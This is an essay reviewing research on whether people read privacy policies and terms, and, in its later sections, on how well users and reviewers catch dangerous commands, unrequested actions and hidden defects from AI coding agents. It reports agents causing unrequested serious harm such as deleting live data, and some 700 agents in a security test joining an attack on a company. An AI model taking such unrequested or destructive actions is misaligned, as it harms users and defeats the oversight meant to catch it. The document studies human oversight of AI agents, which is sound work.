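People spend roughly the same time on a text of 4,700 words as on one of 450. The table shows the average time people spent on texts they saw without following a link, and how many words they could have read in that time at 238 words a minute.

| Text | Words | Mean time | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness app notice, on its own screen | 54–55 | 8–11 seconds | 57–81% |
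| Steinfeld's privacy policy | 451 | about 60 seconds | 53% |
| Consent form for an online study | 481–554 | 26 seconds | about 20% |
| Xiao and colleagues' privacy policy | about 2,000 | 53–72 seconds (estimated) | 10–14% |
| NameDrop's terms of service, students | 4,316 | 51 seconds | 5% |
| NameDrop's terms of service, adults over 50 | 4,741 | 81 seconds | 7% |

The experiments differ in their participants, settings and methods, so small differences between the rows mean little. The means also overstate how long people typically spent on the longer texts. The median student, for example, spent only 14 seconds on NameDrop's terms. Still, the longest text is more than ten times the length of Steinfeld's policy, and people spent only about a third more time on it.

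When people cannot avoid seeing a short text, many read most of a 55-word notice, and some probably read all of a 451-word policy. The claim that nobody reads is therefore wrong for such texts, but it is close to the truth for the policies that companies publish. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* estimates that in 2021 the average policy of a top-ten website took 23 minutes to read, and Microsoft's, the longest, took 152 minutes. If people spend about a minute on a document, a company that wants them to finish it can use about 240 words.

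## Why people agree without reading, and what has been tried

Researchers have suggested that people accept policies unread because reading takes more effort than it is worth. If so, people should read more when a text is short or when they expect to learn something from it. People may also click "agree" out of habit after hundreds of prompts that led to no visible harm, in which case they should be quickest to accept prompts that look familiar.

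Other people may see no point in reading, because they can't change the terms or because they trust the law or the company's reputation to protect them. If so, they would read more when the terms are negotiable and less when they trust the company. Finally, the page layout may lead people to skip the text, in which case a different layout should change their behavior.

### Whether reading is worth the time

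A rough calculation suggests that skipping the agreement is often sensible. A licence agreement in Bakos and colleagues' study would take about nine and a half minutes to read. McDonald and Cranor value an hour of free time at $4.48, so that reading time costs 71 cents. For a $64 program, reading is worthwhile only if it has more than about a 1.1% chance of saving the buyer the whole price. The chance of a bad clause has to be higher still, because the buyer must also understand the agreement and find a seller with better terms.

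The Behavioural Insights Team cites a European survey of 6,045 people in which only 9% said they had regretted not reading the terms of an online purchase. Some of them may have suffered no harm and simply felt that they should have read the terms. But the survey could understate the harm, because people often never find out what a company did with their data.

### Reasons people give

In *Blind Consent?*, Plaut and Bartlett (2011) asked 182 students at an American university how they deal with agreements they must click to accept. About 80% said they read nothing or only the headings. Of these non-readers, 31% said the agreements are too long, 30% that they are all the same, and 23% that they have no choice but to accept. Another 19% thought the agreements irrelevant to them, and 19% didn't care. Some students gave more than one reason. About 13% mentioned the company's reputation, and almost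 nobody said that a court would refuse to enforce a bad term.

Students who enjoy demanding thought were no more likely than others to say they read agreements, which counts against mental laziness as the main cause of not reading. Readers put the chance that a court would enforce an agreement at about 70%, compared with 56% among non-readers. (The paper prints 75% for readers, which does not fit its scale.) Some people may skip agreements partly because they doubt the terms would bind them, even if they don't give that as a reason.

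People may invent such reasons afterwards, so Plaut and Bartlett also ran an experiment. They asked 257 students to try out a fictitious music website and analysed the results from 240 of them. Before the terms of service, each student saw either a standard note or one meant to counter a common belief about such agreements. The terms, adapted from those of iTunes, then appeared either in full in a scrollable box or as a short list of the main points with a link to the rest.

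The table shows how much longer students spent on the full terms after each note than after the standard one.

| Content of the note | Extra reading time |
|---|---|
| These terms differ from other companies' | 62 seconds |
| You can change these terms | 24 seconds |
| These terms contain information relevant to you | 14 seconds |
| Most people read these terms | 8 seconds (could be chance) |
| A reputable company offers these terms | 2 seconds (could be chance) |

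The large effect of the first note suggests that many people skip terms because they expect to learn nothing new. This fits the explanation that people don't think reading is worth the time, since even a short text isn't worth reading if it only repeats what the reader already knows. But none of the notes raised students' scores much on a later quiz about the full terms. An extra 62 seconds is enough to read about 250 words, and terms of service usually run to thousands.

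Some of these results depend on the exclusion of 17 students. When Plaut and Bartlett put them back, the note about relevance no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the effect of the note about changing the terms was only marginal. The note about reputation was a poor test because students who saw it did not rate the website as more reputable. Part of the extra reading may also come from novelty, since any unusual note may interrupt a habit.

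Thirteen of the 240 students refused the terms, and ten of them had seen the short version. Nobody refused when they could pay to change the terms. Nine students paid for changes, five of them to stop the website from sharing their data. So at least some people who would normally click "agree" have preferences about the terms and act on them when they can.

### Habit

In the largest field experiment on habit, *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent prompt. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent, the opposite of what findings in social psychology suggest. The more the prompt resembled a licence agreement, the more often people accepted. Böhme and Köpsell conclude that licence agreements have trained people to accept blindly.

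A perceived lack of choice explains this result more easily than reading time does, because a few polite words hardly change how long a prompt takes to read. A button that presents the decision as voluntary makes it clear that people may refuse, while a prompt styled like a licence agreement suggests that they have to accept. The experiment therefore shows that the look of a prompt affects consent, but not that repetition is the reason.

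A direct test of whether repetition makes people agree without reading would vary the number of harmless prompts they see before a harmful one. *Look Before You Authorize* (Javed and Shehab, 2017) came close. In one experiment, 45 people answered 20 harmless permission requests from Facebook apps, followed by ten that also asked for their Social Security number. People with the ordinary dialog refused 20% of these ten requests. In a separate experiment with two harmless requests first, none of the 20 people with the ordinary dialog refused. If repetition were the main cause, refusals should have been less common after 20 harmless requests than after two, but they were more common. However, the tasks differed, and people in the longer experiment had ten chances to notice the odd request.

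Plaut and Bartlett's survey also does not support the habit explanation, since students who encountered agreements more often were no less likely to read them. But nearly all the students encountered them often, so the survey could hardly have detected an effect.

### The layout of the page

Layout affects which button people press. Bielova and colleagues (2024) tested six cookie banners on 3,947 people in France and found that highlighting the "decline" option had a substantial effect. Gerber, Stöver and colleagues tried coloured highlighting, a timer and a cue about other people's behaviour on 167 participants, and none significantly changed which buttons people clicked. Fewer people accepted tracking when it was off by default. The highlighting results may differ because 167 people, divided among several designs, are too few to detect any but a large effect.

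Pressing one button takes no longer than pressing another, so these experiments provide little evidence about reading. Making links to licence agreements more prominent did little to get software shoppers to open them, although people do read part of a short policy when a website shows it by default.

### A label with the reading time

The trial that best distinguishes between the explanations was one of six that the Behavioural Insights Team ran online for the British government in 2018. The team showed 1,832 people a sign-up page for an invented shop, with a button that led to its privacy policy. When the button had neutral wording, 16% opened the policy, compared with 33% when it had a green tag reading "5 min read".

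Two other buttons did less well. One, with a red circle and a warning that this was the last chance to read the policy, raised the rate to 23%. The other, which addressed people by name and told them they were in control, raised it to 20%, an increase that could be due to chance. The green tag's larger effect suggests that people open a policy more often when they expect it to take little time. If the tag had worked only because it was new or eye-catching, the red circle should have worked about as well. Similarly, Elshout and colleagues had earlier found that a message saying the terms took less than five minutes to read raised the access rate in their mock shops from 9.4% to 19.8%.

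People who saw any of the three new buttons also scored better on questions about the policy. However, the gain was smallest for the green tag (14%), which led the most people to open the policy, and largest for the button with the person's name (22%), which led the fewest. Scores also differed between the groups among people who never opened the policy and so could not have learned from it. The improvement may therefore be partly due to chance.

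A five-minute label is accurate only for documents of up to about 1,200 words. The policies in Wagner's sample of mostly popular sites averaged 4,191 words in 2021. An accurate label for a policy of that length would say "18 min read", and the team did not test whether that would put people off.

The best-supported explanation for why people don't open policies is that reading them takes more time than it is worth. Habit and a perceived lack of choice probably matter more for how people respond to a prompt to agree, but no experiment described here separates the effects of those two. The explanations are compatible, since clicking out of habit saves time on documents that are seldom worth reading.

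### Which ways of presenting terms helped

The Behavioural Insights Team's other five trials measured understanding. Across all six, the team recruited 7,953 people to match the British population by sex, age, region and income. It told them they would answer questions about what they saw, and paid them about 10 pence for each correct answer. Each trial compared an ordinary version of a fictional company's document with three alternatives.

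People who saw the ordinary versions averaged between 3.1 and 4.5 correct answers out of eight. The table lists the 15 alternatives by how much they changed that score.

| Document | Alternative | Change in score (out of 8) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop's terms | Four key terms as questions and answers | +1.23 | Yes |
| Online shop's terms | Four key terms with icons | +1.19 | Yes |
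| Online shop's terms | Full text in a scrollable box | +0.92 | Yes |
| Price comparison site's privacy policy | Explanations that appear as people fill in a form | +0.29 | Yes |
| Price comparison site's privacy policy | Key points with icons | +0.22 | Yes |
| Phone contract | Half the length, with a summary table | +0.15 | No |
| Phone contract | Half the length, with emoji | +0.08 | No |
| Room rental site's terms | Added examples | +0.07 | No |
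| Phone contract | Half the length | +0.04 | No |
| Room rental site's terms | Shorter words and sentences | 0.00 | No |
| Social network's privacy policy | Examples about a character called Sam | −0.04 | No |
| Room rental site's terms | Interactive slider for cancellation fees | −0.09 | No |
| Price comparison site's privacy policy | Key points that open when clicked | −0.12 | No |
| Social network's privacy policy | Boxes for opting in or out | −0.16 | No |
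| Social network's privacy policy | Added icons | −0.24 | Yes |

The three large gains all come from the online shop, where the ordinary version put all the terms behind a link. In the other trials, people already had the full text or a summary on the screen, and changing its presentation did little. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing people the terms at all. The scrollable box contained no summary but produced three-quarters of the gain from the best summary. The small effects are less certain, because about one in 15 comparisons would look significant by chance.

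The shop's summaries helped mainly with the terms they covered. People who saw them answered 81% more questions about those terms correctly than the control group did, and did no worse on questions about other terms. The phone company's summary table raised scores on the five questions it answered by 7% but lowered scores on the other three by 7%. People who saw the table were also more confident that they understood the contract, and they trusted the company more.

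Cutting the phone contract from 1,440 words to 700 also made people more confident, but it did not improve their understanding. In the two privacy policy trials that measured confidence, people's confidence had almost no relation to how well they scored.

Plain language did not help overall either. Readers needed about four fewer years of schooling to understand the room rental site's simpler version, according to a readability formula. This version raised scores by 17% among the 599 people with the fewest qualifications. But the team looked for this effect only after seeing the main results, and it disappeared when they included people who had finished school with A-levels.

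Plaut and Bartlett found a clearer benefit from shorter terms. Students who saw the short version scored 69% on the quiz, compared with 57% for those who saw the full terms. Guessing would have earned about 43%, so students knew roughly a quarter of the answers with the full terms and nearly half with the short version.

The difference between the studies probably comes from motivation. Plaut and Bartlett's students did not expect a quiz, and many would never have read the full terms through. The British participants had money at stake and could read the whole phone contract in six minutes, so a shorter version saved them little time. The British trials therefore probably understate how much shorter terms help ordinary users and overstate how much those users understand.

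Companies may also have reasons to avoid versions that people understand better. The icon summary for the price comparison site slightly improved understanding but reduced people's trust in the company and their interest in its product. The team suggests that icons such as a pound sign made it clearer that the company could earn money from users' data.

### Making people look

Some websites make people wait, or scroll to the end of a document, before they can accept it. Waiting alone seems to have no effect. Javed and Shehab divided 60 people into three groups in their experiment with two harmless requests beforehand. One group could answer each request immediately, another had to wait three seconds, and the third could answer only after an eye tracker detected that they had looked at the permissions for about three seconds.

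Afterwards, the group that had to look identified 67% of the permissions on average, compared with 30% for the group that could answer at once and 27% for the group that waited. Three of the 20 people who had to look refused to give an app their Social Security number and nobody in the other groups did, but that difference is too small to rule out chance.

Most participants later said they had noticed the request and found it strange, but had approved it because they were in a laboratory. Some also thought the app would not work otherwise. The claim to have noticed is hard to reconcile with the low scores of two of the groups. Still, 67% is far more than the 15% who refused, so some people must have understood the request and approved it anyway.

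Toreini, Langner and colleagues (2021) used webcams to apply the same idea to a longer text in *EyeTC*. They offered 62 university students a chance to win €20 in a lottery that had 914 words of terms. The students had to scroll to the end of the terms before they could accept. They spent about two minutes on the terms, long enough to read just over half, and the software did not detect anyone reading carefully.

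Everyone then saw a warning about the importance of reading and had to return to the terms. For half the students, the software highlighted passages that they had not looked at enough. These students spent another 144 seconds on the text, compared with 38 seconds for the others, and answered 10 of 15 questions correctly instead of 8.8. Their total of 266 seconds was enough to read the whole text at an average speed, which takes 230 seconds. (Toreini and colleagues put the reading time at 196 seconds for someone who reads 250 words a minute, but it should be 219.)

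Webcam eye tracking is imprecise, so the software may have highlighted passages that students had already read. Highlighting random passages might have worked just as well, but the experiment had no group to test that. Students in both groups also had strong privacy concerns about the tracking.

Forcing people to read policies takes up the time they were saving by skipping them. Someone who spent 266 seconds on the policy of each of 1,130 websites a year would spend 83 hours in total, even if every policy had only 914 words. The Behavioural Insights Team points out that making customers scroll through terms may lead some of them to abandon a purchase, so companies have little reason to require it.

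A quiz is a stricter check because it tests understanding directly. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) describes an experiment in which 293 parents considered a learning app for children. Each parent saw one of six versions of the app's privacy policy, some with highlighting, explanations or a timed recap, and then took a quiz. In three of the versions, parents who scored below 80% had to review the policy and try again. In the other three, 97.3% of those who scored below 80% still consented.

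Some of these parents may have known the terms that mattered to them and answered questions about the other terms incorrectly. The stakes in an experiment are also low.

### Summaries written by AI

A language model can summarise any policy in a few hundred words, even if the company hasn't written a shorter version. Until recently, few researchers had worked on this. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025) reviewed 103 papers and found only one that discussed summarisation. It warns that tools which answer a fixed list of questions by copying sentences from a policy can leave out important parts, and that they keep the legal language.

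There is still little evidence on how accurate newer tools are. *APPSI-139* (2026) compares summaries of part of one policy. GPT-4o copied out almost the whole text, while Llama 3 70B and Kimi gave fragmented summaries. The researchers judged their own small model, which they had trained for the task, to be the best. This is weak evidence because it comes from one excerpt and the researchers were judging their own model. It is also a poor guide to what current models can do, since the three general-purpose models are far behind the best ones now available.

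*Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) concludes that language models can help people navigate a policy but are not an authoritative source, because of gaps in how they interpret it. This conclusion also concerns older models.

Studies of users are more encouraging. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, built a browser extension that briefly assesses a website's policy and answers questions about it in a chat. In interviews and tests with 22 people, the extension made them more aware of privacy, but they had difficulty deciding whether to trust it. The study was qualitative and did not measure whether people made better choices.

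*Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) examined how an AI assistant affects consent decisions. Participants stated their privacy preferences and then decided whether to consent to various online services, with or without an assistant that explained individual clauses and rated their risk. People who used it understood the policies significantly better and were more likely to identify risky services and refuse practices that conflicted with their stated preferences.

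This is a better test than a quiz alone, because informed consent is meant to let people choose what suits them. But the developers evaluated their own system, and a participant can make a good choice by following a risk rating without understanding the policy. In that case, the quality of the choice depends on the rating.

### Relying on the summariser

A person who reads only a summary of a contract usually can't tell whether it is right. Links to the original clauses help users catch false statements, because they can check a claim against the text in a few seconds. But to discover that the summary has left out a harmful clause, they would still have to read the policy.

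A 240-word summary of a 4,191-word policy has to leave out most of the detail, and someone has to decide what matters. These omissions can mislead people even when the summary is accurate. People who saw the phone company's summary table, in which every entry was correct, knew less about the terms it left out and felt more confident.

A summary's emphasis can also change what people want to do. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw search results on one of four publicly debated issues. Some also saw an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, while a control group saw no summary. The summaries shifted people's attitudes, their intended behaviour and the policies they supported, even when they weren't at the top of the page. They had more influence on people who knew little about the topic or trusted AI more.

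People who ask an AI system to summarise a privacy policy usually know little about what is in it, so they may be easy to influence. If the summariser belongs to the company that wrote the policy, or to one with similar business interests, its owner could steer users towards consent by choosing what to stress, without saying anything false.

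## How often people catch a dangerous command from an AI agent

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by editing files and running shell commands on its user's computer. Shell commands are typed instructions to the operating system that can install a program, delete a folder or send data over the internet. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a widely used coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user sees the proposed action and approves or refuses it.

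Each permission prompt takes seconds to read, but a single task can produce many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, timed 34 people as they each approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They took about eight seconds per action. At that pace, 100 prompts a day would take 13 minutes, or about 50 hours over 230 working days. Yan described the actions in plain language, so developers who have to work out what a shell command does would probably need longer.

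### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to test how well people review these prompts. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

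The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The margin of error is about two percentage points. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Another AI model, reviewing the same commands in place of the user, stopped 937 (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

Some testers may have refused the dangerous command without noticing the danger. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless prompts. If the rate was 3%, as it is for Claude Code's ordinary users, about 32 of the 143 refusals would have happened whatever the command was.

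Other testers may have noticed the danger and approved the command anyway, because they had no files of their own to lose. Most of Javed and Shehab's participants gave a similar reason for approving a strange request in a laboratory. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and might stop more commands, although the testers may have been more careful than usual because they were being evaluated.

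The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but differences in how quickly testers click could also explain it. Fast clickers get through more prompts, so they may have made up more of the group that saw the dangerous command late. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the command at random.

Anthropic published the study to justify replacing prompts with the automatic check as the default in its product. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic staff had said publicly, before the results came out, that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The company's article does not list the dangerous commands, and a different selection might have given the check a lower score. The selection matters less for the human result, because clearly dangerous commands should have been easy for people to recognise too.

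### What the person added to the check

Anthropic gives the two totals, 143 and 937. It also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that a person approved, and that people stopped six that the check let through. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
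| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands. Adding the testers would have raised that to 89.6%, or 943 commands.

People stopped 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the check caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If people's misses were unrelated to the check's, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, not six. Some commands were probably harder for both people and the check to detect as dangerous.

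These figures are averages, and a careful developer could do much better than the typical tester. Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that relying on auto mode's check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action by hand.

### Approval rate and detection rate

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them are clicking through by reflex, but the approval rate alone is very weak evidence of that. It depends on how many of the prompts are harmful as well as on how carefully people review them:

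approval rate = (share harmful × share of harmful prompts approved) + (share harmless × share of harmless prompts approved)

Suppose two prompts in every 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those two and approve the other 99.8%, while someone who never read the prompts would approve 100%. Improving detection from 13.6% to 100% would lower the approval rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

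In this example, an approval rate of 97% means that users refuse 30 prompts in 1,000. At least 28 of those refusals would concern harmless commands, which users may refuse because the agent has misunderstood the task. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. 65% gave the agent's misunderstanding of the task as a reason, and only 34% gave a risky or destructive command.

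Anthropic gave the approval rate as 93% in its earlier article on the automatic check. The rise to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that newer models propose fewer unwanted commands.

Yan's experiment measured both rates, because it fixed in advance which actions were acceptable. The 34 people who decided on every action supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. The tasks required 11 of the 18 actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People approved 94% of the required actions and 40% (96 of 238) of the unrequested ones. They therefore caught about 60% of the unrequested actions, more than four times the detection rate of Anthropic's testers.

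They approved 73% of the actions overall, while a perfect reviewer would have approved 61%. Their rate was lower than the 97% in Claude Code largely because so many of the actions were unwanted. They also had more reason to stay alert, since they saw a bad request every few prompts, and they didn't have to interpret shell commands.

Unrequested actions are not always harmful. For example, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action raises the detection rate to 68%.

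Showing people fewer prompts did not help them catch unrequested actions in this experiment. For another 44 participants, a model automatically approved eight of the required actions, which left 10 prompts. These participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the group that saw all 18 prompts, though the difference could be due to chance. The experiment did not test what happens after hundreds of prompts.

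### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also propose a plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic presents this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, which is plausible because plans come up less often than commands and describe in ordinary language what the agent will do.

A "rejection" may also be an ordinary request for revision. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says the prompt for a plan offers two ways to approve it and a third option, "No, keep planning", which lets the user say what to change. At a rejection rate of 39%, users would send back about 64 plans for every 100 they accept, which is not surprising for first drafts.

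Users may also have good reason to reject plans more often than commands. A plan covers many decisions, any of which the user might want to change, while most single commands are routine steps. People who choose to see a plan have usually decided to review it, and asking for changes then takes little effort.

The 3% also understates how often users object to what an agent is doing, because they can interrupt it without refusing a prompt. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of 107 practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach.

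The rejection rate for plans doesn't measure how often users catch harmful ones, because nobody planted a harmful plan to test them. People may also accept an agent's judgement on large decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, the analysts chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

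### How carefully developers think they review

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission prompts, 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Care matters most for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and more than three-quarters said they check these more carefully.

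In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approve at least one kind of action without close review. This is risky because a command can delete or leak data without leaving a trace in the code.

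Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. It may arise because developers who review less run into more problems.

Both surveys rely on self-reports, so they probably overstate how carefully people review. Wu and colleagues also discarded 251 responses from people who completed the survey too quickly, which is sensible for data quality but may have removed the people most likely to click through prompts.

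People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers had the agent write code that passed the visible checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

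Most participants missed at least one hidden defect. The published numbers imply that six participants caught both of their defects, 16 caught one and missed the other, and 13 missed both. The remaining participant had a result for only one defect, which they missed. If everyone had the same 39% chance of catching each defect, the expected numbers would be about five, 17 and 13. Skill probably made some difference, since the seven advanced programmers caught 57% of their defects and the six beginners caught 17%, but both groups were small.

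An obvious failure made participants more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task without problems came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 cases came from six people. A coding agent usually produces long runs of harmless prompts, so if the effect is real, an occasional visible failure would do little to keep users attentive.

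### Users who switch the prompts off

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, so the agent runs them without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are almost as broad. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or of those with a rule, so either about 48% or about 24% of active users have approved all or nearly all shell commands in advance.

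Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure includes people who did so only once, for a harmless command. Permission checks are turned off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, which is a better measure of how often prompts are absent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

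Turning prompts off is not always careless. Some developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed pay less attention to prompts when the agent works in an isolated environment, where it can do little damage. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can stop a long task that is going wrong, but it may come too late to stop a command that deletes files instantly.

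Anthropic has since made prompts less common. In recent versions of Claude Code, new terminal sessions use the automatic check by default, so users who want to approve each action themselves have to choose Manual mode.

To support this change, Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

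This comparison is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where mistakes are likely to do more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, the share with serious harm would be lower in that mode even if its users were no safer.

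## How much AI-written work reviewers can read

A permission prompt takes seconds to read, but AI systems also write reports and code that take hours or weeks to read. A reviewer may approve such work without checking it properly because they didn't use the time they had, because they read every word but lacked the knowledge to judge it, or because there was more text than anyone could read before the decision was due. Extra time helps only in the last case.

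### A reading budget

The method of the 2008 estimate for privacy policies also works for AI output:

hours needed = words to read ÷ (words read per minute × 60)

If the result is more than the hours reviewers have, they cannot have read everything.

A system card is a developer's report on a new AI model's abilities and safety tests. At 238 words a minute, one person could read a 200-page card with 500 words a page, or 100,000 words in total, in seven hours, which fits in a working day. Someone who approved it after an hour could have read 14% of it, and could have chosen to read the rest.

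In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads to learn how programmers think AI is changing their work. The sample contained about six million words, or 12,000 pages of 500 words, and would take 420 hours to read, or ten and a half working weeks. The researchers instead had a language model label the documents and attach a quotation to each label so that a person could check it. Checking all 109,951 quotations at ten seconds each would still take 305 hours, so the researchers searched for the ones relevant to each of their conclusions.

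The four researchers could have split the reading and finished in under three weeks each. When reviewers say they "could not read it in the time available", they therefore often mean that reading it would have taken too much work. Whether they could have read it depends on the number of reviewers and the deadline.

Reviewers sometimes face a real deadline. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an internal OpenAI security test posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a server they shared, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) takes these figures from the independent evaluator METR. Reading each item for ten seconds would take 194 hours. Signs of the message board had come to light weeks earlier, but nobody recognised in time what they meant, so time was not the only problem.

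For code, the budget needs a rate in lines instead of words. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave professional programmers up to ten minutes to review files that averaged 77 lines, which is about 460 lines an hour. This is only a rough guide to careful review. Some participants may have finished early, but the researchers had also simplified the files and removed their links to other code. They did not measure how many faults people found at that pace.

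Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody must merge into the project. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes a developer, Kun Chen, who runs 20 to 30 AI agents at once and ships around 40 pull requests a day. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) gives typical sizes, apparently medians in changed lines, of 247 and 302 for two groups of agent pull requests and 71 for human ones.

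| 40 pull requests a day | Lines | Hours to review at 460 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| At the typical human size (71 lines) | 2,840 | 6 |
| At the smaller agent size (247 lines) | 9,880 | 21 |
| At the larger agent size (302 lines) | 12,080 | 26 |

One person could just about review 40 human-sized changes in a day. If those 40 changes were the size that agents make, the same person could read only 30% to 37% of the lines in eight hours. The true number of lines is probably higher, because a few very large changes add many lines without moving the median. But some changed lines are deletions or generated files, which take little reading. Chen has largely stopped reviewing code. He writes detailed plans beforehand and has an automated system check the result.

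### What the records of code review show

Much of the evidence on how people review agents' code comes from AIDev, a collection of pull requests that five coding agents made on the code-sharing site GitHub. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a "like"). These date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents were much weaker than today's.

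*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of these pull requests. Another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and people visibly took part in the remaining 16%. These figures include pull requests that nobody merged, so they don't mean that 84% of agents' code was merged without human review. A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

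People may not treat agents' code very differently from other people's. In projects that had both kinds, 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones showed some human involvement. But about a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Counting comments therefore overstates how much people evaluate agents' code.

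The numbers also depend heavily on what counts as a human comment. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) uses AIDev projects with at least 500 stars and reports that only 1,249 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests (11%) had no human comment. The other 9,799 had at least one, but Duma and colleagues found human involvement in only 5,350, even though their sample also included less popular projects. The choice of projects can't explain this difference, so the two studies must have used different definitions or different versions of the data.

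Agarwal and colleagues also studied a separate collection of GitHub projects, and these newer data suggest that unreviewed merges have become rarer. The share of merged agent pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same share as for human pull requests. However, for 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, whereas 22% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

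Merge times are a more direct sign of how little reading some changes get. Russo found that 58% of merged agent pull requests in AIDev were merged within six minutes of being opened. At 460 lines an hour, a reviewer can cover 46 lines in that time. Pull requests that drew any review or comment, including one from a bot, took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. When Russo compared agents and people in the same projects, 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes without any comment, compared with 2.9% of people's.

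Someone may have read the code carefully before some of these fast merges. Several agents open pull requests through the account of the developer who started the agent, and that developer may have read the code on their own computer first. Bots can also merge changes. The records show that little reading happened between opening and merging, but not whether the developer had read the code earlier.

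According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Destefanis and colleagues found that larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that unmerged pull requests also touched more files and failed more automated checks. Reviewers may therefore reject large changes because these contain more faults, because nobody wants to read them, or both. The results don't suggest that reviewers generally approve a change because it is too long to read.

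### Whether reviewers become less careful

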